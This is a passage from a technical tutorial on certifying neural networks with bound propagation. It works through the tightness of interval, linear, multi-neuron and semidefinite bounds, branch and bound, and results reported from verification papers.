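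Forward mode can also be looser. Suppose a hidden value h = ReLU(z), with z in [−2, 2], feeds two neurons in the next layer, p = h + 1 and q = h, and the output is p − q. The output is always 1. A backward pass starts with p − q, substitutes (h + 1) − h, and gets exactly 1, because the coefficients of h cancel before any relaxation takes place. Forward mode relaxes h first. With lower slope 0 it has 0 ≤ h ≤ z/2 + 1, and so

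−z/2 ≤ p − q ≤ z/2 + 2,

which allows anything from −1 to 3. Once h has separate upper and lower functions, nothing records that p and q contain the same h. A zonotope also works forward, but its extra symbol for the error in h appears in both p and q and cancels, so it gets exactly 1 too.

The two modes can be combined by running forward mode to bound the hidden layers and then a backward pass from the output. This takes less computation than a backward pass from every layer.

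### Optimising the lower slopes

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so one can search for the best slopes. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this with a method now known as α-CROWN. The final lower bound is a function of all the slopes, and neural network training software can compute its gradient. The method runs a backward pass, moves each slope a small step in the direction that raises the bound, resets any slope that has left [0, 1] to the nearer end, and repeats. The bound is valid after every step, so the user can stop at any time.

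In the example, suppose both neurons share a slope α that starts at 1. The lower bound is −2α, so its derivative is −2. With a step size of 0.25, the slope moves from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0, and the bound rises from −2 to −1 to 0. The next step would take the slope to −0.5, so the method resets it to 0.

The area rule always sets the lower bound's slope α to 0 or 1, but the best slope is sometimes strictly between them. Suppose a connection skips the ReLU, so that the network's output is ReLU(z) − z/2 with z in [−2, 2]. This equals |z|/2, so its minimum is 0. Replacing ReLU(z) with its lower bound αz gives (α − 1/2)z, whose minimum is −1 if α is 0 or 1, and 0 if α = 1/2.

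If the pre-activation bounds stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as solving the linear program with triangles, a result that *Fast and Complete* takes from Salman and colleagues. But the pre-activation bounds of later layers depend on the slopes in earlier layers, so gradient steps can tighten them too, and tighter intervals lower the upper lines. A linear program cannot do this, because its constraints would not be linear if l and u were variables. In an experiment in *Fast and Complete*, Xu and colleagues found that the linear program gave a much tighter bound than LBP with its default slopes, but that LBP gave the tighter bound after a short optimisation. They report that the optimisation can also be ten to a hundred times faster than solving the linear program.

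Gradient steps cannot lower the upper bound of 3 in the example because that bound uses only the upper lines, which have no free slope, and the pre-activation bounds are already exact. A bound below 3 requires reasoning about both neurons together or splitting the problem into cases.

α-CROWN remains in use and continues to gain new activation functions. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, verify a network that reconstructs images sent over a noisy radio link. It uses PReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a learned slope s instead of replacing them with zero. If s lies between 0 and 1, the lower line can have any slope from s to 1, and s = 0 gives the ordinary ReLU. Replacing PReLU with ReLU would have made verification simpler, but at a cost of about two decibels in image quality. In tests with two real radios, the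 worst reconstruction error they observed was 0.082, against a certified bound of 0.128.

### Sigmoids and other smooth activations

The backward pass needs only an upper and a lower line for each activation function, so it works for other functions once such lines are found. The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), tanh and arctan all bend upwards for negative z and downwards for positive z. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three cases.

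- If l ≥ 0, the curve bends downwards throughout. Any tangent lies above it, and the line joining its two ends lies below it.
- If u ≤ 0, the roles swap, with a tangent below and the joining line above.
- If l < 0 < u, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches the curve at some point d ≥ 0. The lower line starts at the right end and touches the curve at a point d ≤ 0. If the touching point would lie outside [l, u], the line joining the two ends takes its place.

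There is no simple formula for d, so they find it by repeatedly halving an interval. For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], the upper line touches the curve near z = 0.92 and has slope 0.204. At z = 2 the line reaches about 0.935, while the sigmoid and the interval bound are both 0.881. At z = −2 the line meets the curve at 0.119, far below the same interval bound. A linear bound can therefore be looser than an interval bound at one end of the range and much tighter at the other. In their experiments, networks with these activations took about 20 percent longer to certify than ReLU networks. They also tried replacing some of the lines with parabolas, which turns the final step into a quadratic optimisation problem.

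Chevalier and colleagues make the sigmoid's lines adjustable, as α-CROWN does for the ReLU. A tangent has two parameters, slope and intercept, but they depend on each other. The sigmoid has slope s at the points where 2s(cosh z + 1) = 1, so the tangent touches at

z = ±arccosh(1/(2s) − 1),

and the intercept is σ(z) − sz. The plus sign gives upper lines and the minus sign gives lower ones. On [−2, 2], any slope from 0.105 to 0.204 gives a valid upper line, and gradient steps can search this range.

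Chevalier and colleagues compared their method with α-CROWN on randomly generated networks with four sigmoid layers. With 500 or 1,000 neurons per layer, their bounds were at most about 1 percent tighter. With 5 or 10 neurons per layer, they ranged from 28 percent tighter to 33 percent looser. The researchers attribute the looser results to their use of plain IBP for the pre-activation bounds, since α-CROWN computed better ones. Their method was 8 to 360 times faster.

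### Products and softmax in attention

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, contain operations with more than one varying input. Their attention layers compute scores by multiplying pairs of values that both depend on the network's input. Softmax then turns the scores into weights, and the layer multiplies these weights by other values.

For a product, the bounds are planes. If x lies in [l, u] and y lies in [l′, u′], then (x − l)(y − l′) is never negative, and multiplying out gives

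xy ≥ l′x + ly − ll′.

In the same way, (u − x)(y − l′) ≥ 0 gives

xy ≤ l′x + uy − ul′.

Both right-hand sides are linear in x and y, so the backward pass can continue through them. The error can be large. For example, if x and y both lie in [−1, 1], the lower plane equals −1 at x = y = 0, where the product xy is 0.

We can break softmax into operations that already have linear bounds. The weight for score s_i is e^(s_i) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. The exponential function is convex, so a tangent bounds it from below and the line joining its endpoints bounds it from above. The reciprocal of a positive number is also convex, so we can bound it the same way, and multiplying by it is a product like the one above. Following Moore's advice about repeated variables, we can avoid this product by dividing top and bottom by e^(s_i), which gives 1/(1 + Σ e^(s_j − s_i)), with the sum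 over all other scores.

Software such as auto_LiRPA combines known bounds for a fixed list of operations in this way. *Closing the Loop* bounds a function of several variables in one step. It starts from piecewise-linear surfaces that enclose the function over a grid of points. For any choice of slopes, it moves a plane down until it lies on or below the lower surface at every grid point. The surface is linear between grid points, so the plane lies on or below it everywhere. It constructs the upper plane similarly. Every choice of slopes gives valid bounds, so gradient steps can optimise the slopes too.

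Xu and colleagues tested linear bounds on a Transformer that classified the sentiment of sentences with 82.0 percent accuracy. When an attacker could replace one word with a synonym, IBP verified only 0.6 percent of test sentences. Forward mode verified 60.6 percent, and forward mode followed by a backward pass verified 65.0 percent. With up to six replacements, the two linear methods verified 35.0 and 38.7 percent. On an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence one word at a time and updates its state with the same layer at each word, neither linear method verified any sentences, even with one replacement.

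## Why do the bounds loosen with depth?

When computing bounds, an LSTM that reads a twenty-word sentence is at least twenty layers deep. Bounds usually get looser as networks get deeper, for two separate reasons. Intervals lose information at affine layers, even in a network without activation functions. Linear bounds lose no information at affine layers, but they lose precision at unstable neurons.

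### Intervals lose precision at affine layers

The first layer of the example network maps (x1, x2) to (x1 + x2, x1 − x2). Suppose we apply this map repeatedly, with no ReLUs in between. The second application gives

(x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1 and (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2,

so two layers together simply double both inputs. The true radius therefore doubles every two layers. The interval radius doubles at every layer, because each new value is a sum or difference of two old ones and IBP adds their radii.

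| Layers | True radius | Interval radius | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | none |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2-fold |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 4-fold |
| 10 | 32 | 1,024 | 32-fold |

The bounds loosen because the dependency problem compounds over layers. Linear bounds avoid this problem. After ten layers, a backward pass gives the exact outputs, 32·x1 and 32·x2.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give the general rule. For affine layers with weight matrices W(1), …, W(L), and inputs that can each change by ε, the output radii are

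true: |W(L) ⋯ W(1)| ε, interval: |W(L)| ⋯ |W(1)| ε,

where ε stands for a vector with that value in every entry. The true radius comes from multiplying the matrices first, which lets terms of opposite sign cancel. IBP takes absolute values first, so nothing can cancel. Mao and colleagues define tightness as the true radius divided by the interval radius. It is 1 when intervals are exact, and 1/32 for the ten layers above.

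Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) use the same two-input map in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. They note that interval widths over k layers grow like ρ^k, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of |W| in absolute value. Here ρ is 2, while the eigenvalues of W itself are √2 and −√2. The excess therefore grows by a factor of √2 per layer on average, reaching a factor of 32 after ten layers.

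Intervals stay exact at any depth if no contributions cancel. For two affine layers, all paths from a given input to a given output must contribute with the same sign. Networks with only non-negative weights meet this condition, but few others do. Mao and colleagues show that if no weight is zero, a designer who meets the condition can freely choose only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in a d × d product matrix. For d = 10, that is 19 signs out of 100.

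### Interval growth in a random network

Training starts from random weights, for which we can estimate the growth by hand. Kaiming initialisation, a common scheme, draws each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, where n is the number of values entering the neuron.

1. A normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ has mean absolute value σ√(2/π). For σ = √(2/n), this is 2/√(πn).
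2. A neuron's radius is the sum of n incoming radii, each multiplied by an absolute weight. The affine layer therefore multiplies the average radius by n · 2/√(πn) = 2√(n/π). At width 512, this is about 25.
3. A ReLU turns [−r, r] into [0, r], which halves the radius. The factor for the whole layer is then √(n/π), or roughly 13.

Six such layers widen the intervals more than four million times.

The estimate assumes that the weights are independent and symmetric about zero, and that the biases are zero. Individual intervals can be off-centre, as long as [l, u] is as likely as [−u, −l]. A neuron that is always on keeps the full width of its interval, and its mirror image, which is always off, loses all of it, so the average loss is still half.

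*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) derives the same factor, written as n/2 times the mean absolute weight, and measures it over 100 random draws of a seven-layer convolutional network. With Kaiming weights, the average factor was 13.54 for layers with n = 576 and 19.15 for n = 1,152. The formula √(n/π) gives the same values to two decimals.

Mao and colleagues' analysis suggests that almost none of this growth comes from a widening of the neurons' true range. For two affine layers with random weights and n neurons between them, they find a tightness of about √(π/(2n)), so at width 500 the intervals are about 18 times too wide. This happens because IBP adds up n absolute values, which gives a sum proportional to n, while the n terms in the true calculation have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a sum of order √n.

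With ReLUs, about half the hidden neurons are off, which raises the tightness by a factor of √2 and lowers the excess to about 12.6 at width 500, again √(n/π). At this initialisation, the true radius stays roughly constant while the intervals grow. Smaller weights would slow the growth of the intervals but shrink the true range by the same factor, leaving the tightness unchanged.

### Linear bounds lose precision at unstable neurons

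For an unstable ReLU with bounds l < 0 < u, the gap between the upper line and the ReLU is widest at z = 0. The ReLU is 0 there, and the line is at

−lu/(u − l).

On [−r, r] the gap is r/2, so both neurons in the example network have a gap of 1. The position of the interval matters as much as its width. A neuron adds little error if its input interval barely crosses zero. For example, [−0.1, 3.9] is as wide as [−2, 2], but its gap is just under 0.1.

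If the upper and lower lines of every neuron are parallel, as in Fast-Lin, the errors add up in a simple way. *BernBRS* (2026) proves that the upper and lower linear functions for the output then differ by

Σ |Λ_i| g_i,

where the sum runs over all neurons in all layers. Here g_i is the vertical distance between neuron i's two lines, and Λ_i is the coefficient of that neuron's value in the backward pass. For a ReLU with parallel lines, g_i is the gap above, and for a stable neuron it is zero. In the example, both coefficients and both gaps are 1, so the sum is 2. This matches the functions x1 and x1 + 2 that parallel lines give.

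Errors from early layers also pass through all the later ones. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) states this for approximations in general. If layer k adds an error of at most δ(k) and can stretch existing differences by a factor of at most α(k), the accumulated error satisfies

e(k) ≤ α(k) e(k−1) + δ(k).

The bounds also depend on the shape of the region over which the lines must hold. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "geometric loss", from enclosing the reachable pre-activations in a simpler shape, from "functional loss", from the linear function chosen over that shape. It shows that α-CROWN has no functional loss at a ReLU layer, because its best lines reach the exact minimum over the box. But the box can be much larger than the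 reachable set. If that set is a ball in n dimensions, the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

In the example, the box accounts for the whole remaining error of the upper bound. The upper lines give

y ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2.

At z1 = z2 = 2 both sides equal 4, so we cannot lower this plane without making it invalid for the box. But the network only reaches points in the diamond with corners (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). The bound y ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1 holds at those corners, and therefore throughout the diamond, because y is convex. Substituting z1 + z2 = 2·x1 gives y ≤ x1 + 1, whose maximum is 2, the exact answer. Intervals can therefore still loosen the bounds from linear methods, which use them to choose their lines.

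### Wide bounds produce wider ones

Each gap depends on l and u, so wider bounds in one layer increase the gaps of unstable neurons in the next and also make more neurons unstable.

A simple model shows how these effects combine. Suppose that the intervals in a layer all have radius r, with r at most 1, and that their centres are spread evenly between −1 and 1. A neuron is unstable if its centre lies within r of zero, so a fraction r of the neurons are unstable. An unstable neuron with centre c has a gap of (r² − c²)/(2r), which averages r/3. Averaged over all neurons, stable ones included, the gap is

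r · r/3 = r²/3.

Doubling the radius quadruples the error. From layer to layer, the radius then follows a recurrence of the form

r(k+1) = a·r(k) + b·r(k)²,

where a is the growth without any relaxation error and b measures how strongly the weights pass the gaps on.

With a = b = 1, a radius of 0.01 grows to only 0.011 over ten layers, but a radius of 0.1 grows to 0.61. A perturbation that starts ten times as wide therefore ends up about 55 times as wide. Extra layers add little error while r is far below a/b, but above that level the errors compound quickly. Once r exceeds 1, all the neurons are unstable, and the average gap approaches r/2. The error is then roughly proportional to r, so the radius grows by a roughly constant factor per layer. The model is crude because it treats all neurons in a layer alike and leaves out cancellation between coefficients in the backward pass.

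Counts of unstable neurons are consistent with this. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, a 2017 paper, examined networks trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 0.1. In every network, the number of ReLUs that the method could not prove stable rose with perturbation size, and in one network it rose sharply just beyond 0.102. Chiu and colleagues likewise attribute the difficulty of verifying large perturbations to a rapidly growing number of unstable neurons and increasingly loose relaxations.

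An experiment by Vorobyov and Ilyushin shows how much the hidden layers' bounds matter. They split CROWN's computation between two processors to save memory, and replaced some of its bounds on hidden neurons with interval bounds to limit communication. They compared the final bounds with those of ordinary CROWN on handwritten-digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer, where each pixel could change by up to 0.02.

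With two layers, the results agreed up to rounding because no hidden bounds needed replacing. With four layers, the lower bound on a class score fell by as much as 5.64, and with six layers by as much as 792. The drop therefore grew about twelvefold per added layer. The random-weight formula gives a factor of 9 at this width, which is of the same order, but two trained networks are weak evidence for a rate.

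### Measured looseness

Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, measured how several methods change with depth. Each of their networks is the difference of two subnetworks with only non-negative weights, trained to reproduce a function of one input. They divided the width of the computed output range by the width they found by sampling. Sampling can miss the extremes, so the ratios may slightly overstate the looseness. The averages over five trained networks were:

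| Method | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| Zonotopes | 1.16 | 1.44 |
| CROWN | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| α-CROWN | 1.002 | 1.002 |

The zonotope and CROWN bounds loosened with depth, as expected. The IBP bounds became tighter, because intervals are exact within each subnetwork at any depth and lose precision only at the final subtraction. The α-CROWN bounds stayed within about 0.2 percent of the sampled range at both depths, so most of CROWN's excess width on these networks came from its fixed choice of slopes.

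In another test on small regression networks, Fingerhut and colleagues changed the inputs by up to 0.05 and compared more depths. The zonotope ratio rose from 1.08 with two layers to 1.14 with four and 1.38 with eight.

The number of inputs had a far larger effect. For a function that was nonlinear in only two of its inputs, the zonotope ratio was 1.65 with two inputs, 1.77 with 20 and 360 with 100. A likely reason is that every uncertain input widens the pre-activation intervals, including those of neurons that handle the nonlinear part. By the recurrence above, precision would then drop suddenly once enough of these intervals contain zero.

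Training can matter more than architecture. Mao and colleagues trained the same four-layer convolutional network in several ways on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For networks trained against pixel changes of 2/255, tightness was 0.001 after adversarial training, which uses attacked images but no bounds, so the intervals were about a thousand times too wide. After training on interval bounds, tightness was 0.80, so the intervals were a quarter too wide. For changes of 8/255, tightness was 0.007 after adversarial training and 0.98 after training on interval bounds.

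When Mao and colleagues increased the depth of networks trained with intervals from 3 to 13 layers, tightness fell quickly up to seven layers and then rose again. The deeper networks also fitted their training data less well, which suggests that training had tightened the intervals in a way that reduced accuracy. When width increased from half to 16 times the standard, tightness declined gradually throughout.

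For image classifiers, Salman and colleagues compared the largest radius they could prove safe with the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded. Even when they solved the linear program with triangles exactly, the attack's radius was 1.5 to 5 times the proven one, across networks of different sizes and training methods. Part of that gap may exist because the attacks missed smaller changes that would have succeeded.

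In transformers, the bounds can loosen within a single attention head, before any heads are stacked into a deep network. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) develops a certificate for attention heads that was tighter than both CROWN and α-CROWN on every head tested, typically by a factor of four to twenty. The paper attributes the extra looseness of those two methods to bounding one operation at a time.

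### Depth or unstable neurons?

Depth alone does not loosen linear bounds. If we put a ReLU after every layer of the ten-layer map from the start of this section, and add biases large enough to keep all the pre-activation intervals positive, then every neuron is stable and every ReLU returns its input. LBP is exact for this network, and would still be exact with a thousand such layers. IBP's bounds on the ten-layer network are still 32 times too wide.

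Intervals can therefore become loose without any unstable neurons. Mao and colleagues confirmed this for trained networks by measuring tightness for input changes so small that no ReLU switches on or off. On a small digit classifier, this measure differed from the exact tightness by at most about 0.5 percent for pixel changes up to 0.05. They also note that only about 1 percent of neurons are unstable at the perturbation sizes researchers usually study.

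Unstable neurons, for their part, can loosen linear bounds without any depth. The Max-Cut network from Soltanalian's hardness argument has one hidden layer, with two ReLUs for each edge of a graph. Take a graph with 20 vertices and an edge between every pair, which makes 190 edges and 380 ReLUs. Every pre-activation ranges over [−1, 1], so all 380 neurons are unstable. For an edge with difference z = xi − xj, the two upper lines add up to

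(z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1.

LBP therefore returns an upper bound of 190. The true maximum is 100, which we get by dividing the vertices into two groups of ten.

The number of unstable neurons alone is a poor measure of looseness, because each neuron's contribution depends on its gap and its coefficient. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, make a similar point about which ReLUs to replace with linear functions. Earlier work chose neurons that were often unstable and had little influence on the output. Han and Kim instead look for the neurons that cause the largest errors, scoring each by the width of its interval times its largest relevant outgoing weight. The width is only a rough substitute for the gap, since [−0.1, 3.9] and [−2, 2] have the same width but different gaps.

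Depth affects linear bounds indirectly. A deeper network has more neurons that can become unstable and more layers through which early errors can grow. None of the experiments above varied the depth while holding the unstable neurons and their gaps fixed, so they do not show how much each effect contributes.

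## How can lost tightness be recovered, and at what cost?

Optimising the slopes tightens linear bounds, but only up to a limit shared by every method that relaxes one neuron at a time. A verifier can get past this limit only by relaxing several neurons together or splitting the problem into cases, and either can take far more computation than a backward pass.

### The convex relaxation barrier

The tightest linear program that relaxes neurons one at a time uses the triangle relaxation for each unstable ReLU and the tightest pre-activation bounds that such programs can provide. Computing those bounds requires solving two more linear programs for every hidden neuron, layer by layer. Salman and colleagues call the resulting limit on tightness the convex relaxation barrier. Optimised slopes can give tighter bounds than a linear program with fixed pre-activation bounds, but they cannot exceed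 this limit.

Applying the Lagrangian dual to the exact network does not get past the barrier either. The dual turns each constraint into a penalty term and gives a valid bound even for a non-convex problem, so the network does not have to be relaxed first. But Salman and colleagues prove that, for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other activation functions, the best bound from this dual equals the one from the tightest single-neuron relaxation.

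In the example network, the program's maximum for y is 3, while the network's true maximum is 2. The upper sides of the two triangles are the lines that gave LBP's bound y ≤ x1 + 2, so the program's maximum is at most 3. The point x1 = 1, x2 = 0, h1 = h2 = 1.5, where h1 and h2 are the two hidden values, satisfies every constraint in the program and gives y = 3.

In 2019 Salman and colleagues measured how much this limit matters in practice. They solved the tightest linear programs on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes, using more than 22 years of processor time. They compared the results with those from Wong and Kolter's fast dual bound and an exact mixed-integer solver with a one-hour limit. The table gives results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each figure is an upper bound on the robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies or could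 misclassify after a small change. A range means that the exact solver ran out of time on some images.

| Training | Pixel change | Exact solver | Tightest linear program | Fast dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| On the dual bound | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

In the first two rows, the enormous extra computation lowered the limit by about 10 percentage points and still left it at least 17 points too high. Faster or better single-neuron methods could not have closed that gap. In the third row the gap is under three points, so the barrier matters much less for networks trained to have tight bounds. Even the exact solver left about 28 percent of the images undecided on the ordinary network, which has only 200 ReLUs.

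### Constraints on several neurons

The linear program allows both hidden neurons to be high at once, which the network cannot do. The inequality that holds on the diamond of reachable pre-activations,

h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1,

rules this out and gives the exact maximum of 2. Constraints on single neurons cannot imply it, because they all permit the unreachable point z1 = z2 = 2 with h1 = h2 = 2.

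k-ReLU, which Singh and colleagues published in 2019, computes joint constraints for groups of k neurons in the same layer. A group has 2^k on/off patterns. Within one pattern all k ReLUs are linear, so the possible values form a region with flat sides. The smallest convex region around all these pieces supplies the constraints. PRIMA, by Müller and colleagues (2022), approximates that convex region instead of computing it exactly, which makes it practical to treat many overlapping groups.

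The number of possible groups is the main obstacle. A layer with 1,000 unstable neurons has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, therefore pick just two or three neurons from a single layer, using a score that estimates where single-neuron bounds are loosest. Their constraints have the form

Σ ε_k (h_k − s_k z_k) ≤ t,

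where each ε_k is −1, 0 or 1 and s_k is the slope of one of the neuron's two lines. For the upper lines, two neurons give 4 such constraints, three give 20 and four would give 72, which is why the method stops at three.

The inequality for the example has this form, with both ε_k equal to 1 and both slopes equal to 1/2. The method finds the offset t by going through the on/off patterns of the chosen neurons and keeping the loosest result. In the example, the left side equals x1 if both neurons are on, −x1 if both are off, and x2 or −x2 if only one is on. None of these can exceed 1, so t = 1.

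Shmuel and Katz added their method to the verifier Marabou and tested it on 344 robustness problems for digit classifiers, with a limit of 14,100 seconds (almost four hours) per problem. Marabou solved 202 problems with its usual single-neuron bounds and 301 with the partial method. The full version, which uses joint constraints for nearly all neurons, solved only 94 because computing the constraints took too long. On a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, plain Marabou solved 33 of 100 problems, the partial method solved 98, and the full version solved none. The full version did best on one network, which contained products and a softmax, solving all 36 problems compared with 29 for the partial method and 10 for plain Marabou.

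### What joint constraints can and cannot express

With unlimited computation, we could relax all the neurons of a layer together and get exact bounds for a network with one hidden layer. The output is a linear function of the hidden values, and a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over the smallest convex region containing it. Computing exact bounds for such networks is NP-hard, so no efficient method can find this region's constraints in every case.

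With more layers, even perfect joint constraints within each layer can fail. Take one input x in [−1, 1] and two neurons, h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(−x). One of them is always zero, so a second layer that computes

h1 − ReLU(h1 − h2) = min(h1, h2)

always returns 0. The smallest convex region around the reachable pairs (h1, h2) is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). It contains the point (1/2, 1/2), where the second layer would return 1/2. If a method passes on only a convex region from one layer to the next, it cannot prove an upper bound below 1/2 for this network. An exact bound requires constraints that link both layers, or a split into the cases x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0.

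### Cutting planes in the backward pass

In optimisation, an inequality such as h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1 is called a cutting plane. Every point the network can reach satisfies it, but it cuts off part of the relaxed region. A linear program can include it as another constraint. The backward pass keeps only one linear function, so it has to handle the inequality differently.

The solution is a multiplier. Because (z1 + z2)/2 + 1 − h1 − h2 is never negative, we can add any non-negative multiple of it to an upper bound:

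y ≤ h1 + h2 + β·((z1 + z2)/2 + 1 − h1 − h2), for any β ≥ 0.

With β = 1, the hidden values cancel before any relaxation, leaving x1 + 1. In a larger network, we can use gradient steps to search for good values of β, as we do for the slopes.

GCP-CROWN uses cutting planes to recover tightness, and BICCOS derives new ones from cases that a verifier has already settled. The benefit of these cuts varies. In experiments by Chiu and colleagues on 14 image classifiers, with input changes of limited Euclidean length, BICCOS verified at most 1.5 percentage points more images than β-CROWN, a similar method without cuts.

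### Splitting on the signs of neurons

Branch and bound splits the problem into two cases, one where a chosen unstable neuron's pre-activation is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. In each case the neuron is linear and adds no error of its own. The bound for the whole problem is the worst bound among the cases. If it is still too loose, the verifier splits again.

Splitting the example on z1 gives two cases:

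- If z1 ≥ 0, then h1 = z1 and y ≤ z1 + z2/2 + 1 = 3·x1/2 + x2/2 + 1, which can reach 3.
- If z1 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0 and y ≤ z2/2 + 1 = (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, which can reach 2.

The first case still has an upper bound of 3, so one split has not tightened the overall bound. Splitting that case on z2 as well gives y = 2·x1 when both neurons are on and y = x1 + x2 when only the first is on. Neither exceeds 2, so the bound is now exact and the specification y ≤ 2.5 holds.

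These calculations took the maximum over the whole input square, although each case contains only part of it. This did not loosen the bound here, but it can. Suppose the output were y + 2·x1. When both neurons are off, the output is 2·x1, which reaches 2 on the full square but cannot exceed 0 within this case, because 2·x1 = z1 + z2 and neither z1 nor z2 is positive. *Closing the Loop* notes that plain neuron splits may fail to tighten linear bounds for this reason.

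β-CROWN, which Wang and colleagues published in 2021, adds the split constraints with multipliers. If z1 and z2 are at most zero, then for any non-negative β1 and β2

2·x1 ≤ 2·x1 − β1·z1 − β2·z2.

Setting both multipliers to 1 makes the right side zero, which is the exact answer. In the backward pass, the multipliers only change the coefficient of each split neuron's pre-activation before the pass continues to the previous layer. This adds little computation, and a graphics processor can bound many cases at once.

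Split constraints also determine whether branch and bound is complete. Some combinations of signs contain no inputs. For example, if one neuron's pre-activation is x and another's is x − 1, the first cannot be off while the second is on. A method that ignores the constraints may compute a bad bound for this empty case and have no unstable neuron left to split. Xu and colleagues pointed out this problem in 2020 and used a linear programming solver to detect empty cases, but only where necessary. Their verifier was about 30 times faster than a basic version that used linear programs for every bound. Multipliers can also detect empty cases. Adding β·(−x) + β·(x − 1) = −β to an upper bound lowers it without limit as β grows, which is possible only if the case is empty.

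### Why the number of cases can explode

Good bounds often let the verifier stop long before it has tried every combination of signs, but not always.

A network that adds up 40 copies of the example, each with its own two inputs, has a true maximum of 80, but linear bounds give 120. A proof that the output never exceeds 100 must lower the bound on at least 20 copies from 3 to 2 in every case. Each copy takes three cases to resolve, so a proof that relies on sign splits and single-neuron relaxations needs 3^20 cases, about 3.5 billion. With the joint constraint, 40 inequalities give the exact maximum of 80 without any split.

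In practice, trees are often much smaller. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines optimised slopes with β-CROWN's branch and bound, on five image classifiers. They report trees of 163 to 2,535 nodes, depending on the network. They also found that the bound nearly always improves from one split to the next along a path. Their method therefore makes several splits at once and searches for the depth at which the proof first succeeds, instead of bounding every case on the way. This reduced average verification time by 17 to 30 percent on 500 problems.

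### Choosing what to split

The order of the splits can matter as much as how quickly each bound is computed. A common rule, BaBSR, splits the neuron with the largest estimated improvement in the bound. Another, FSB, tries several candidate splits before choosing one, which takes longer per split.

Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, use a failed proof to choose which neuron to split. A linear bound on a box reaches its worst value at a corner, which they find from the signs of the bound's coefficients. They run the real network at that corner, and if the output is unsafe, the corner is a counterexample. Otherwise the failure comes from the relaxation, and they compute the gap between each unstable neuron's upper line and the ReLU at that point. They weight each gap by the neuron's coefficient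 and split the neuron with the largest weighted gap. They leave out errors from the lower lines because optimising the slopes can already reduce those.

In the example, the upper bound x1 + 2 is largest along the edge x1 = 1. At the corner (1, 1), the real output is 2, so this point is not a counterexample to y ≤ 2.5. The upper line is exact for the first neuron, where z1 = 2, but 1 too high for the second, where z2 = 0. The rule therefore splits the second neuron.

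Tests on three classifiers of small colour photographs gave mixed results. The table shows the mean number of branches and, in brackets, the share of problems that timed out.

| Network | BaBSR | Counterexample-guided | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 1,699 (0%) | 8 (0%) | 6 (0%) |
| Wide | 33,533 (3%) | 52,884 (4%) | 19,768 (2%) |
| Base | 63,474 (5%) | 48,757 (4%) | 34,936 (3%) |

The median number of branches was at most 52 for every rule and network, so a few very hard problems account for most of the branching. The counterexample-guided rule usually matched or beat BaBSR, but on the wide network those few problems raised its average above BaBSR's.

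Clip-and-Verify reduces the work by discarding inputs for which the proof is already complete. The α,β-CROWN team added it for the 2025 verification competition, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The idea works well on the example. The bound y ≤ x1 + 2 proves y ≤ 2.5 wherever x1 ≤ 0.5, so only inputs with x1 between 0.5 and 1 remain. On this smaller box both pre-activations lie in [−0.5, 2], and each upper line becomes 0.8·z + 0.4. Their sum gives

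y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4,

which completes the proof without splitting a neuron. The team reports that clipping reduced both problem size and running time by more than half when verifying certain stability properties of neural network controllers.

### Semidefinite relaxations

A semidefinite relaxation describes h = ReLU(z) by the constraints h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h² = h·z, which only that value of h satisfies. It introduces a variable for each product of two quantities, arranges these variables in a matrix, and requires the matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. This condition captures relations between neurons that single-neuron triangle relaxations omit.

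A short calculation for the example gives the same bound as the basic semidefinite relaxation. Let s = h1 + h2 and d = h1 − h2. Adding the two quadratic equations gives

(s² + d²)/2 = x1·s + x2·d.

Since s is not negative, x1·s ≤ s. Also, x2·d ≤ (1 + d²)/2. Together these give s² ≤ 2s + 1, so s ≤ 1 + √2, about 2.41. This bound is looser than the joint constraint's exact 2, but it is tight enough to prove y ≤ 2.5 and doesn't require choosing a group of neurons first.

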